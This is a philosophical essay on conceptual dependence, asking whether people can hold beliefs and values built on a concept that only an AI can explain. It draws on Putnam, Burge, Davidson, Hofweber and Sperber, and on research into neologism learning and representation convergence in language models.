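# Reasoning with concepts only an AI can explain: conceptual dependence and the ownership of conclusions

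## What is it to depend on someone else for a concept?

Conceptual dependence is reliance on someone else for the content of a concept used in one's own beliefs or reasoning. It differs from epistemic dependence, the philosopher John Hardwig's term for reliance on someone else for the evidence or reasons behind a belief. A patient who believes a growth is benign because a surgeon said so depends on the surgeon for evidence. If the patient has only a hazy idea of what "benign" means, the patient also depends on the surgeon for the content of the belief. People live easily with both kinds of dependence, partly because another person can nearly always explain the word. But an AI might come to sort cases by a concept that no person can fully explain, and people might then use that concept to reach conclusions about how to live and what to value.

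Every thought, hope or fear has a content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* describes as the something that one thinks, hopes or fears. Concepts are the parts of these contents. For example, the belief that elms lose their leaves and the wish for an elm in the garden share the concept of an elm. The content of a concept is what it contributes to a thought, and its extension is the set of things it applies to. Two concepts can have the same extension but different contents. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, but a person can think that a frog has a heart without thinking anything about kidneys. Grasp of a concept, which comes in degrees, is the ability to apply it to new cases and draw inferences with it without going back to its source.

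In philosophy, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains, testimony includes any case of one person telling another something. Someone who believes a neighbour who says the library closes on Mondays takes a fact on trust, but already knows what a library is and could walk over on Monday to check. If a tree surgeon says the tree by the gate is an elm, a listener who believes it but cannot tell an elm from any other large tree takes more than a fact on trust. Looking at the tree would not help the listener check, because they do not know what to look for.

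People usually borrow a fact and a concept together, but they can borrow the concept alone. Someone who wonders whether a ring is gold has not yet accepted anyone's word about the ring. Yet unless they can test metal themselves, what "gold" means in their question depends on other people's knowledge.

### Elms, gold and arthritis

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam built a theory of meaning on such cases in 1975. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of both was the same, something like "a common deciduous tree". Yet when he used the word "elm", it applied to all elms and no beeches. If he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong, rather than right in some private sense of the word that covers both trees. Since nothing in his head distinguished the two, something outside it must have determined which trees the word applied to.

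Putnam's answer was a division of linguistic labour. Many people wear or sell gold rings, but only a few can tell whether a ring is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word "gold", but only those few need to know how to test for it, and the others can ask them when in doubt. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, whereas earlier philosophers had treated every word like a hammer, which one person can use alone.

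People who depend on experts for a concept still have to know something about it themselves. A man who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger", however much zoologists know about tigers. Each community sets its own minimum, which varies from word to word. English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards, but they don't have to be able to tell elms from beeches.

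Putnam wrote mainly about words. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) extends the point to beliefs with a thought experiment in three steps. In the first, a patient has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

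Burge next imagines that the patient's body, sensations and behaviour are exactly the same, down to the words he hears and utters, and that only the people around him are different. Doctors and dictionaries in this community apply "arthritis" to inflamed joints and to various other ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge concludes that this patient has no beliefs about arthritis at all, because nobody there has the concept to pass on to him. His word means something else, and what he believes about his thigh is true. The two patients therefore have different beliefs even though they are internally identical.

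Burge's case also separates the two kinds of dependence more clearly than the elm example does. Nobody told the patient that he had arthritis in his thigh. He formed that belief himself, from his own aches, but still relied on others for its content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Crane, Georgalis and Wikforss among those who reject Burge's reading and hold that the patient never had the concept of arthritis. On their account, he used a wider concept of his own in both communities, one that also applies to thighs, so the doctor corrected his vocabulary but not his opinion about his leg. The patient's reaction is some evidence against this, since he thinks he was mistaken and wants another diagnosis. But a critic can reply that anyone who finds a word narrower than expected will look for a different word. If Burge is right, the patient had a deferential concept, one whose content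 in his thought is determined by how other people use the word. François Recanati has analysed how such a concept could work.

### The assembly and the concept K

In a hypothetical case, an assembly of a hundred citizens must choose between two fifty-year plans, A and B. They consult an AI, which reports that Plan A is low in a quality that no language has a word for. It labels this quality K and says the assembly should reject any plan low in K. The members give it other cases, real and made up, and it classifies every one. It also describes K in ways they partly follow. They find that they agree with it on simple cases, but they cannot classify a new, more complicated case themselves.

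Researchers already recommend inventing a word for such a quality. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes new words for concepts that machines have and people lack, and uses chess as an example. Grandmasters can discuss each other's play in few words because they share terms such as "fork" and "pin", which players developed by playing and talking about many games. People who want to understand how the chess program AlphaZero plays should expect to need a new vocabulary for that too.

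Naming a concept is easier than grasping it, though. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever imagine a program that detects stop signs in photographs. They suppose that the program really responds to some enormously complicated structural property of the images, almost certainly one that no human mind could grasp. They call it S, and remark that our language now has a way to express it. The assembly's members can likewise say "K", ask about K and vote on K from the first day, but this doesn't show that they grasp it.

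It also doesn't help to say that "low in K" just means "worth rejecting". Cappelen and Dever describe a bank that hires an adviser to work out which loan applications to accept. If someone asks the adviser what feature he looks for, and he answers that he looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances, he is holding something back, because he has explained why he looks for the feature without saying what it is. In the same way, good planning is the reason to look for K, and citing it doesn't explain what K is.

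Do the members of the assembly have the concept K at all? *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is* (Abath, 2020) describes Christopher Peacocke's proposal that the conditions for attributing a concept to someone are weaker than those for mastering it. According to Peacocke, we can attribute the concept of red to someone if they sincerely assert some sentence containing the word "red", have some minimal knowledge of the kind of thing it stands for (that it is a colour, say), and defer to other members of their linguistic community in using it. The members of the assembly assert that Plan A is low in K, and they know that K is a quality that plans have more or less of. They also defer, but to an AI, and it is not obvious that an AI belongs to anyone's linguistic community.

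Cappelen and Dever think that anyone who lets experts fix the meanings of words, and who grants that artificial systems can have contents of their own, has little reason to insist that the experts be human. The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which many philosophers would not grant. *Technohybridism* (2026) is more cautious. It describes a division of linguistic labour that has gained a non-human participant, whose contributions derive statistically from human usage and then feed back into it, but it does not treat AI systems as semantic agents in the sense that people are.

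Abath's own proposal helps with the question of degree. On this view, to have the concept of arthritis is to know what arthritis is, and "knowing what" can be partial. "Knowing that" cannot, since it makes no sense to say that someone knows in part that Martin Scorsese directed *Taxi Driver*. Burge's patient knows in part what arthritis is, because most of his answers to that question are true and one is false. The assembly falls short in a different way, because what its members would say about K may be true but covers only the simple cases.

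### Explaining and being understood

The phrase "a concept only an AI can explain" seems self-contradictory. If the AI can explain a concept K, its listeners should come to understand K, and one of them could then explain it to somebody else. If none of them comes to understand it, the AI doesn't seem to have explained anything.

The verb "explain" is ambiguous. It can mean giving an accurate account of a concept, or part of it, or it can mean getting a listener to understand the concept well enough to apply it to new cases alone. A lecturer can explain a concept in the first sense even if no student learns it. The AI gives the assembly explanations in this first sense, and the members partly understand them. So an AI-only concept is one that an AI can apply and partly describe, but that no person can at present explain in full.

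"At present" covers obstacles that vary greatly in difficulty. The mildest is that nobody has explained the concept yet. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, gives the example of Isaac Newton, who had many thoughts about the limits of particular series while developing the calculus. These thoughts were often correct, but neither he nor anyone else fully grasped what a limit was, and his best attempts to explain it were confused. Later mathematicians found a definition that students now learn in a term. Greenberg also uses such cases to argue that deference cannot be the general explanation of how people think with concepts they half understand, since Newton had no better-informed mathematician to defer to. If K is like the limit in 1700, the assembly's dependence may end as soon as somebody finds a better description.

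A concept's explanation may instead be too long for any one person to follow, even if a person could understand each step. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers an AI that understands every subject at a level that a very talented person could just about reach in one subject, after a lifetime of study and perhaps with AI help. He also considers the possibility that reaching that level would take people a few generations of joint work. A community might then understand a concept collectively, with each member understanding only part of it. Putnam's picture would fit this case less well, because a single assayer can have the whole skill of identifying gold.

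Or the concept may lie beyond human capacity, so that no amount of time or teaching would enable a person with an ordinary brain to grasp it. Conitzer does not see how anyone could be confident that no such concepts exist, and offers quantum physics as some evidence that people are already near a limit, since a century of work has brought little progress towards an intuitive understanding of it. This seems weak evidence if grasping a concept means being able to apply it and draw inferences with it, because physicists do both with quantum concepts every day, even though they lack an intuitive picture of what is going on.

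The members of the assembly would struggle to tell these obstacles apart. Someone who has listened to the AI for a month and still cannot classify a new plan does not know whether the AI described the concept poorly, whether learning it takes years, or whether they could never have learned it. They could ask the AI, but they would have to take its answer on trust too.

### Where the concept turns up in the reasoning

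A borrowed concept can do its work on the way to a conclusion and then drop out, or it can stay in the conclusion. Written out, the AI's argument to the assembly is short:

1. Plan A is low in K.
2. The assembly should reject any plan low in K.
3. So the assembly should reject Plan A.

K appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Every member of the assembly knows what it means to reject Plan A. They could reject it without the AI's help, and anyone could check a year later whether they had. But they depend on the AI for the reasons. One premise is a judgement about what the assembly should do, so K has an evaluative role even though it isn't in the conclusion.

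Suppose now that the assembly goes further and makes a rule for its successors that no plan may be low in K. Here the concept is part of the conclusion. Those who vote for the rule do not fully know what they are voting for, and in hard cases somebody will have to ask the AI what the rule requires. A member might even come to care about K for its own sake, as people care about fairness, and would then hold a value without being able to recognise most instances of it.

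### Why the question arises

One way to direct a very capable AI is for people to state their values first and have the AI pursue them. Some proposals would instead give people time to work out their values with AI help, perhaps over a long period of reflection. Conitzer illustrates how values fixed in advance might fail. His chapter consists largely of memoirs by imaginary humans whom ants have somehow aligned with themselves, so that the humans do what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts.

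In the opening memoir, the humans build bridges for the ant colonies and spear anteaters, but never study anything. Then the ants begin to die in large numbers. The humans do not know what is happening or whether they should respond, and the colonies collapse. The ants have no concept of infectious disease, so they could not have asked for protection against it.

Giving the humans more freedom helps less than one might hope. In one memoir, they are allowed to study the world but must otherwise act much as before. They identify a fungus as the cause, but the colonies still die. In another, they are only allowed to inform the ants, and they can tell them where food and predators are but can't explain disease. A third memoir lets them act on their theory as long as the ants could recognise each action. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal,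 and many colonies eventually collapse. The restriction still makes some sense, because elsewhere in the chapter, unrestricted humans with a built-in satisfaction in killing anteaters set up anteater farms to have more of them to kill.

Steering an ant away is like rejecting Plan A, in that the reasons involve an unfamiliar concept but the action itself is familiar. The antifungal can't be described in terms familiar to an ant, so an ant that approved it would not know what it was approving. Conitzer's ants cannot give even that kind of approval, since they have no way to borrow the concept of disease. The assembly can at least name K, ask about it and follow part of the answer, and this is much of the appeal of reflection with AI help. People who reflected this way could revise their values in the light of concepts they now lack, including some that only the AI could explain.

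## Can an AI have concepts that no person can explain?

Philosophers disagree about whether the idea of concepts beyond human reach makes sense. The strongest version of the idea is that some creature's entire system of concepts is closed to us. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher of language Donald Davidson (1973) argued that nobody could ever have grounds for believing in such a creature.

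### Davidson on translation

Davidson identifies a system of concepts with a language, or with a set of languages that can be translated into each other. A visitor from another planet would have wholly different concepts only if no significant part of its language could be translated into ours. But if we can't translate any of the noises it makes, we need some other reason to think they are a language.

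One suggestion is that a language organises the world or experience. Davidson replies that organising a closet means arranging the shirts and shoes in it. A language that organises the world must likewise pick out things in it, and if the visitor picks out much the same things as we do, its language will be a lot like ours. Another suggestion is that a language fits the evidence. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory, so this suggestion amounts to saying that the visitor's sentences are mostly true even though we cannot translate them.

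Davidson's last step uses a requirement that the logician Alfred Tarski placed on theories of truth. For each sentence of a language, the theory must yield a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the German sentence in the first. Davidson thinks this requirement captures our best understanding of truth, and concludes that we have no understanding of truth apart from translation. If so, we can't use "mostly true but untranslatable" to tell a foreign language from noise.

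This step seems the easiest to resist. Someone can believe that an undeciphered tablet truthfully records a harvest without being able to translate a word of it. Davidson could answer that they assume somebody could translate it in principle, but that is a weaker requirement than being able to recognise a translation now.

Davidson also imagines an interpreter from Saturn. In his example, Saturnian can be translated into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian can't be translated into English. He asks how we would know that the interpreter was translating Plutonian, or anything else. The assembly has a similar problem when the AI describes K. The members can follow the AI's English, but they have no independent way to check the description against K.

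He leaves more room for gaps in translation. A language may have simple predicates for which another language has no predicate that applies to exactly the same things, and we can make sense of this as long as we can translate most of what surrounds them. K would be a predicate of this sort, since the rest of what the AI tells the assembly is ordinary English and both sides agree on what a plan is.

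Even a small gap can be hard to identify, though. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and a companion admires the handsome "yawl". (Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands.) The companion may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. We usually choose whichever interpretation makes the speaker more reasonable, but Davidson thinks no general principle or evidence can force the choice. Likewise, if the AI says a plan is low in K and the members see nothing wrong with it, the AI may have a concept they lack, or it may have a concept close to fairness and be wrong about the plan.

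Davidson says in passing that he will neglect asymmetries, cases in which one language can be translated into another but not the reverse. This is a large omission for AI. A language model can paraphrase nearly anything a person says, so people can draw on plenty of ordinary conversation to interpret it, even if they cannot follow everything it does.

### Truths that people cannot conceive

Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), accuses Davidson of idealism, the view that what exists depends in some way on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the thesis Nagel objects to as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, then it is possible that someone who counts as one of us conceives that it exists. Counting as one of us means having mental abilities not much greater or smaller than Nagel's own.

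Nagel's argument begins with people who have a permanent mental age of nine and can never understand the general theory of relativity. He then imagines a whole species like this. Its members could have a language that might translate into part of ours. If such a species existed and we never had, space and time would still be as relativity describes them. Any philosopher of that species who denied that there were truths beyond their concepts would be mistaken, and Nagel thinks there are probably truths beyond our concepts too.

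The example makes it hard to believe that reality stops where human concepts do. It is less effective against Davidson's point about recognition, since we can describe what the imagined species is missing only because we understand relativity ourselves. A more capable AI would be in our position in the example. It could tell people that they were missing something, but they would still have to decide whether to believe it.

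*Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (Hofweber, 2018) makes a similar comparison with honeybees. A bee can represent where the nectar is, but not that Greece has an economic crisis, and other creatures might be as far above us as we are above the bee. Hofweber distinguishes two kinds of fact that we could not state. A fact is de facto ineffable if we cannot state it only because we lack the time and memory. For example, nobody will ever state the distance between every pair of grains of sand on Earth, because there are about 10²⁴ grains, but anyone could state each distance separately. A fact is completely ineffable if people could not think or say it even with unlimited time and memory. Even a creature that had mastered our language could not communicate such a fact to us.

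Our lack of a word for a fact does not make the fact completely ineffable, because the creature could lend us its word. Hofweber invents the predicate "is wallereanesfsa" as an example, and suggests that borrowing it might let us represent a property without understanding it. On this view, the members of the assembly may already be able to express the fact that Plan A is low in K.

Hofweber thinks a deeper limit would come from structure. Many human sentences say that some object has some property, but "the bridge fell because the bolts rusted" joins two whole sentences. If people need more than one structure to describe what they already know about, it would be surprising for them to happen to have every structure that reality requires. A borrowed predicate would not help people express a fact that lacked the structure of a predicate applied to an object.

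People might have such a limit without ever finding something they could see but not describe. Hofweber explains how with an analogy from arithmetic. Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number. Someone who knew only whole numbers and these operations would never come across a half, and would have an answer to every sum they could write down. Human concepts may be closed in a similar way, so that the causes and explanations of things we can describe are also things we can describe. But if the person who knew only whole numbers were given ½, they could reach 1½, 2½ and many others, and one new concept from an AI might likewise let people reach more.

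Hofweber does not accept the conclusion of these arguments, because they depend on an assumption about language that he thinks is probably false. In *Conceptual Idealism Without Ontological Idealism* (2018), he defends a form of idealism. On this view, electrons would exist without us, but the range of what anyone could truly think or say about reality is tied to human minds, and nothing is completely ineffable.

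Matti Eklund's book *Alien Structure* (2024) is about languages that differ from ours in structure. In *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), Eklund defines one language as alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of expression or additional ways of combining them. Mahant (2025), in a review of *Alien Structure*, explains that new vocabulary and odd grammar are not enough. A language that used the word "milk" as a whole sentence would not be alien, because English can express the same thing as "bring me some milk". Eklund believes that alien languages are possible mainly because he thinks it would be a miracle if the familiar ones included every kind. By Eklund's definition, K is not alien, since it is an ordinary predicate that applies to plans.

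Eklund allows that we can describe alien structure from outside, as he does in the book, but not that we can present it, since that would take a sentence with the same structure as the fact. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies that we could borrow the alien word and stipulate that ours has whatever logical form the original has. Richardson admits this might be impossible in practice but sees no reason it should be impossible in principle. People might lack direct understanding, which is hearing a sentence and thereby having the thought it expresses, but they could still have indirect understanding, which is knowing that the sentence means such and such. For example, a member of the assembly who hears that Plan A is low in K knows the sentence means that Plan A has a low degree of whatever the AI calls K.

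How difficult it would be to understand an AI's concepts directly depends on which concepts AI systems actually have.

### Concepts without names

A neural network can sort cases by a quality that nobody has named. When a language model reads a text, it converts the text into lists of numbers, and each layer of the network computes new lists from earlier ones. A list of several thousand numbers gives the position of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in this space is another list of the same length. To measure how far a text lies along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

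score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h is the network's list for the text and w is the direction. Suppose the score is high for angry letters and low for friendly ones, including letters the network has never processed. Researchers can then add a multiple of w to h while the network runs. If the network writes angrier replies, the direction affects its behaviour as well as separating the two kinds of letter.

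Such a direction sorts new cases and influences what the system does with them, which are two of the main functions of a concept. It can form without anyone having a word for it, because training only adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs improve. Some philosophers would deny that anything in a network has content, but the direction can perform these functions whether or not they are right.

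Researchers name an AI's concepts after finding them, and a familiar name can be misleading. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single number inside a network that tracked positive and negative sentiment reasonably well, and they called it the sentiment neuron. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* recommends giving it a new label, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people call sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

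The same paper uses the board game Go for its example of a concept that people may lack altogether. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in their second game astonished experts. The program may have recognised some general pattern in the position, but in 2025 people still did not know what the pattern was. But superhuman play is only indirect evidence of unfamiliar concepts, because a program can also win by calculating further ahead with familiar ones.

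In a small experiment in the paper, the researchers looked more directly for one of a model's own standards. They had Gemma, a small Google language model, answer each question in a set several times and score its own answers. They then trained a new word, a machine version of "good", on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively. When asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma's average scores for its own answers were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a modest difference, partly because it gives nearly everything a 4. But the experiment did show that Gemma's standard includes rating refusals low.

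### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new word with its own embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged. They put the word into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer", and paired each request with a reply that had some chosen quality and a typical reply that lacked it. An algorithm then gradually adjusted the new embedding so that the model favoured replies with the quality. The model learned the word's meaning from 2,100 examples, without being given a definition.

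The researchers trained new words for seven qualities in Gemma-3-4B-IT and tested them on 100 new questions. They also asked the model what each word meant, which the training had not covered. It explained the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers checked such explanations by putting them into the request in place of the new word and measuring whether the model still behaved the same way.

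The table gives the results of Hewitt and colleagues. A score of 0% means the model behaved as it normally does, and 100% means it showed the quality as strongly as the training examples did. For the long descriptions, a stronger model condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions into one instruction.

| Quality | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
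| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the words themselves, so the model could put most of what it had learned into English. The exception was the word for using "like" a lot. Gemma used this word almost perfectly, but the synonyms it gave included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect. The researchers had initialized the word's embedding as a copy of the one for "single", so Gemma was probably describing the starting point instead of what it had learned. An AI could similarly classify every plan correctly by K and still give the assembly a fluent but mistaken account of K.

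Other explanations looked wrong to people but worked on machines, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an informal first experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word for one-sentence answers. When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of another Google model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering, by about a quarter of the full effect.

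These synonyms show that a word can affect two models in a way no English speaker would predict. But they don't reveal an unfamiliar concept, since people already understand brevity and flattery, and anyone could learn that "lack" goes with short answers. The researchers chose all seven qualities themselves, so the high scores in the table don't show that a model could describe a concept people don't have.

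One of their other experiments comes closer to K. They trained three words together, one for short answers, one for answers that contained more numbers, and one for "likely" answers, meaning those to which a Gemini model would give a higher probability than it gave a reference answer. Anyone can understand this definition of "likely", but without consulting Gemini it would be very hard to tell which of two answers it would give the higher probability. Gemma partly learned to apply this quality, producing likely answers 67% of the time with the trained word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt.

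### Do capable systems end up with human concepts?

Some researchers expect most AI concepts to be familiar ones. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that most details of a thing do not affect anything far away from it, and that a short summary captures the details that do. For example, the exact positions of the molecules in a gas hardly matter to someone outside the container, but the temperature and pressure do. Any system that learns to predict the world efficiently, whether a brain or a neural network, should then arrive at roughly the same summaries. If this is right, K is probably either a rare exception or a familiar quality that nobody has recognised yet.

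The platonic representation hypothesis is a similar claim about the insides of networks. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes it, models with different designs, training data and goals represent things in surprisingly similar ways, and their representations become more similar as the models improve. The models may therefore be converging on a single accurate representation of the world, although researchers disagree about what it would be.

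To test this, researchers need a way to compare two networks. One method finds which items in a set each network places closest to a given item, then counts how many of these neighbours the networks share. Centred kernel alignment instead compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items and gives a score between 0 and 1. Scores can be high by chance, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) repeated the comparison with a correction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models still share more neighbours after the correction, but most of the increase in centred kernel alignment with model size disappears. Large models might therefore all place a robin close to a sparrow but differ in how they relate birds as a whole to furniture.

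Even the evidence about neighbours is in dispute. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that far fewer neighbours match in larger sets of items, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues think the method at least partly explains the drop. If the set grows a hundredfold, an item's ten nearest neighbours will be much closer to it, so the models have to match on finer distinctions to get the same score.

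Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that their centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly they represent the same inputs, averaged 0.864 before training, when the parameters were still random, and 0.612 after it. Much of the resemblance must therefore come from the models' common design, and training made them less alike. The trained models still represented their inputs similarly but differed in how they reasoned, which is evidence against convergence on concepts if having a concept includes drawing inferences with it.

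*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models and found another reason for caution. Three of them reliably grouped words for related topics together, but only one reliably grouped words that look different and mean the same. This suggests that the models track which words occur together in their training text more than what the words mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that two networks can have similar internal structures without representing the same thing.

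These tests compare models with each other, and two models could converge on a concept that no person has, much as Gemma and Gemini both respond to "lack" in a way that people do not. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the platonic hypothesis to people. If human brains also approximate the ideal representation, then models should match brain activity better when they are larger, have trained on a wider range of tasks, or work with images as well as text. But such a match would only show that brains and models have something in common. Models might also have concepts that people don't, just as adults share most of a nine-year-old's concepts and have many others.

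*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* predicts that the gap between human and machine concepts, which has narrowed as machines approached human ability, will probably widen again once machines surpass people, because nobody yet knows how to do what those machines will do. On the present evidence, this seems more likely than complete convergence. Partial convergence could still be useful, because an AI that places K close to fairness could start from fairness when explaining K.

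### Can an AI put its own concepts into words?

In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (2026), the mathematician Asvin G. argues that AI systems at the time formed only implicit concepts. The paper defines a concept as anything that changes how one searches for a solution. An implicit concept, such as a chess player's feeling that a position looks dangerous, changes which available moves one tries first. An explicit concept has a name and makes new moves available.

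The standard example is the puzzle of the seven bridges of Königsberg, which connected four areas of land. People wanted to know whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. They could only try routes one at a time, and each failure ruled out only that route. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters an area in the middle of a walk must also leave it, so every area except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. All four areas had an odd number, so no such walk exists. Mathematicians now call the number of connections at a point its degree. Better intuitions about which route to try next would never have led to this concept, which lets anyone solve any puzzle of the same kind by counting.

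On this account, AlphaGo's training gave it very good intuitions about which moves to consider, but its concepts stayed fixed during a game. Asvin G. thinks that a language model's concepts are likewise fixed while it works on a problem, and that no AI system could do what Euler did and invent a concept to solve the problem at hand. This conclusion seems hasty for language models. A model's embeddings and other weights don't change while it writes, but it can write down a definition and use it ten lines later, which is roughly what a mathematician does on paper.

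Part of the essay is also out of date. Asvin G. wrote that AI systems were not yet proving deep theorems, and imagined a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 10,000 pages that gave no insight into why it was true. An actual proof, made with AI, followed in November 2026. Asvin G. also holds that sufficiently hard problems in mathematics regularly require new explicit concepts. If he is right, AI systems that solve such problems have probably started to create these concepts, or else implicit concepts and a lot of computation can achieve more than he expected.

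A correct proof does not show which of these is right. If a definition that first appeared in an AI proof also helped with other problems, as degree did, that would be good evidence of explicit concepts. Asvin G. suggests that people put so much effort into explicit concepts because they are poor at long calculations. A system with far more computing power may need them less.

The distinction also suggests that implicit concepts are more likely to remain AI-only. An AI that had formulated an explicit concept could probably teach it, as Euler taught his readers the concept of degree. The more worrying case is an implicit concept with a label, such as the word that Gemma used almost perfectly and described as "solitary". K seems to be another example, because the AI can classify every plan but its descriptions of K help the members only with simple ones.

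### How hard are the concepts to explain?

There is good evidence that AI systems have concepts that nobody has explained yet, which is the mildest of the three difficulties. People can learn some of these concepts, since chess grandmasters have learned a few of AlphaZero's.

The full explanation of some concepts is also plausibly too long for anyone to follow. Gemini calculates how probable an answer is by multiplying and adding a huge number of numbers. A schoolchild could do any one of these sums, but nobody could do them all, so the whole calculation is de facto ineffable in Hofweber's sense, like the distances between the grains of sand. A shorter explanation might still be possible. People predicted the behaviour of gases from temperature and pressure without tracking any molecules, and someone might find a similar shortcut for the probabilities Gemini calculates.

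No experiment so far supports the strongest claim, that people could never understand some AI concepts, however much time and teaching they had. The case for it depends on analogies with bees and nine-year-olds. A person with unlimited time and paper could work through the network's calculations and classify any plan by K, which is some reason to doubt the claim. But it is unclear whether that person would then understand K or would only be running the AI by hand.

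## Can a person believe something without grasping its key concept?

The members of the assembly will sincerely say that Plan A is low in K. It is less clear that they believe it, since in most cases they could not tell whether a plan was low in K. Anthropologists face a similar problem when they report that people believe in a religious mystery which those people regard as beyond human understanding. Sperber (1997) argued in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs* that such people do believe what they say, but in a different way from how they believe that it is raining. He compares the word "belief" to "jade", which covers two minerals that look alike but have different chemical structures.

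### Sperber on half-understood beliefs

Sperber starts with a mouse that runs when it notices a cat approaching. The mouse's mind must have somewhere to keep information that it acts on without further question. Sperber calls this store a data-base, and people need one too. Some thoughts must count as beliefs simply because they are in the store, and Sperber calls these intuitive beliefs. Attaching the label "I believe this" to a thought isn't enough to make it a belief, because someone could entertain the labelled thought as a daydream. They would also have to believe the labelled thought, which would take another label, and so on without end. People use intuitive beliefs freely as premises, often without knowing how they arrived at them. For example, someone who sees leaves under a bare tree comes to believe, without any conscious reasoning, that the tree has lost its leaves.

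People can also have thoughts about thoughts. For example, Mary might believe that Peter thinks the Earth is flat, that John said the Earth is flat, and that the hypothesis that the Earth is flat is absurd. The idea of a flat Earth occurs in all three beliefs, but the rest of each belief keeps Mary from using it as a fact about the Earth.

Sometimes part of a belief gives a reason to accept the idea embedded in it. Sperber writes such a belief as V(R), where R is the idea and V is what he calls a validating context, such as "my teacher, who knows about these things, said that R". V can also be a proof or a divine revelation. Someone with V(R) in their data-base will assert R and agree when others assert it. Sperber says this person believes R reflectively, even if R itself is not in the data-base.

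Sperber rejects the obvious objection that people always take R out of its context as soon as they trust the source, a view he calls "disquotational incontinence". He accepts that they do so in some cases, such as when a railway employee tells a traveller that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45. The traveller will soon simply believe this, and may go on believing it long after forgetting who said so.

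His main counterexample is a pupil, Lisa, whose science teacher says that there are millions of suns in the universe. Until then, Lisa has only used "Sun" as the name of a single object. She trusts the teacher and forms three intuitive beliefs:

1. The teacher, who is reliable about such things, said that there are millions of "suns".
2. There are millions of things like the Sun.
3. There are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by that.

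None of these is quite what the teacher said. Still, Lisa now says herself that there are millions of suns, and can infer some things from it, such as that there are many suns. Sperber concludes that she believes it reflectively.

Sperber gives two reasons why Lisa's belief should stay embedded in her belief about the teacher. The first, from his earlier papers, is caution. If people used half-understood ideas as freely as well-understood ones, they could contradict themselves without noticing. Sperber still finds this reasonable but admits that it isn't decisive, because the human mind may be badly designed. The second reason is that Lisa has no choice, because a mind has a limited stock of concepts at any given time. She can put a word in mental quotation marks as a placeholder for a concept she lacks, which in Sperber's terms lets her think about the concept but not with it.

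The second argument works best for people who lack a concept altogether. If having a concept is knowing what something is, and people can know this in part, as Abath proposes, then Lisa may already have part of the concept of a sun. It isn't obvious why she couldn't store a belief that contained it.

Sperber's other pupil, Bob, is harder for Abath's proposal to handle. Bob hears at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He knows every word in the sentence but has only a very vague idea of what it would mean for the three to be one. He believes the sentence must be true, whatever it means. An AI's description of K could leave a listener in the same position, even if it used only everyday words.

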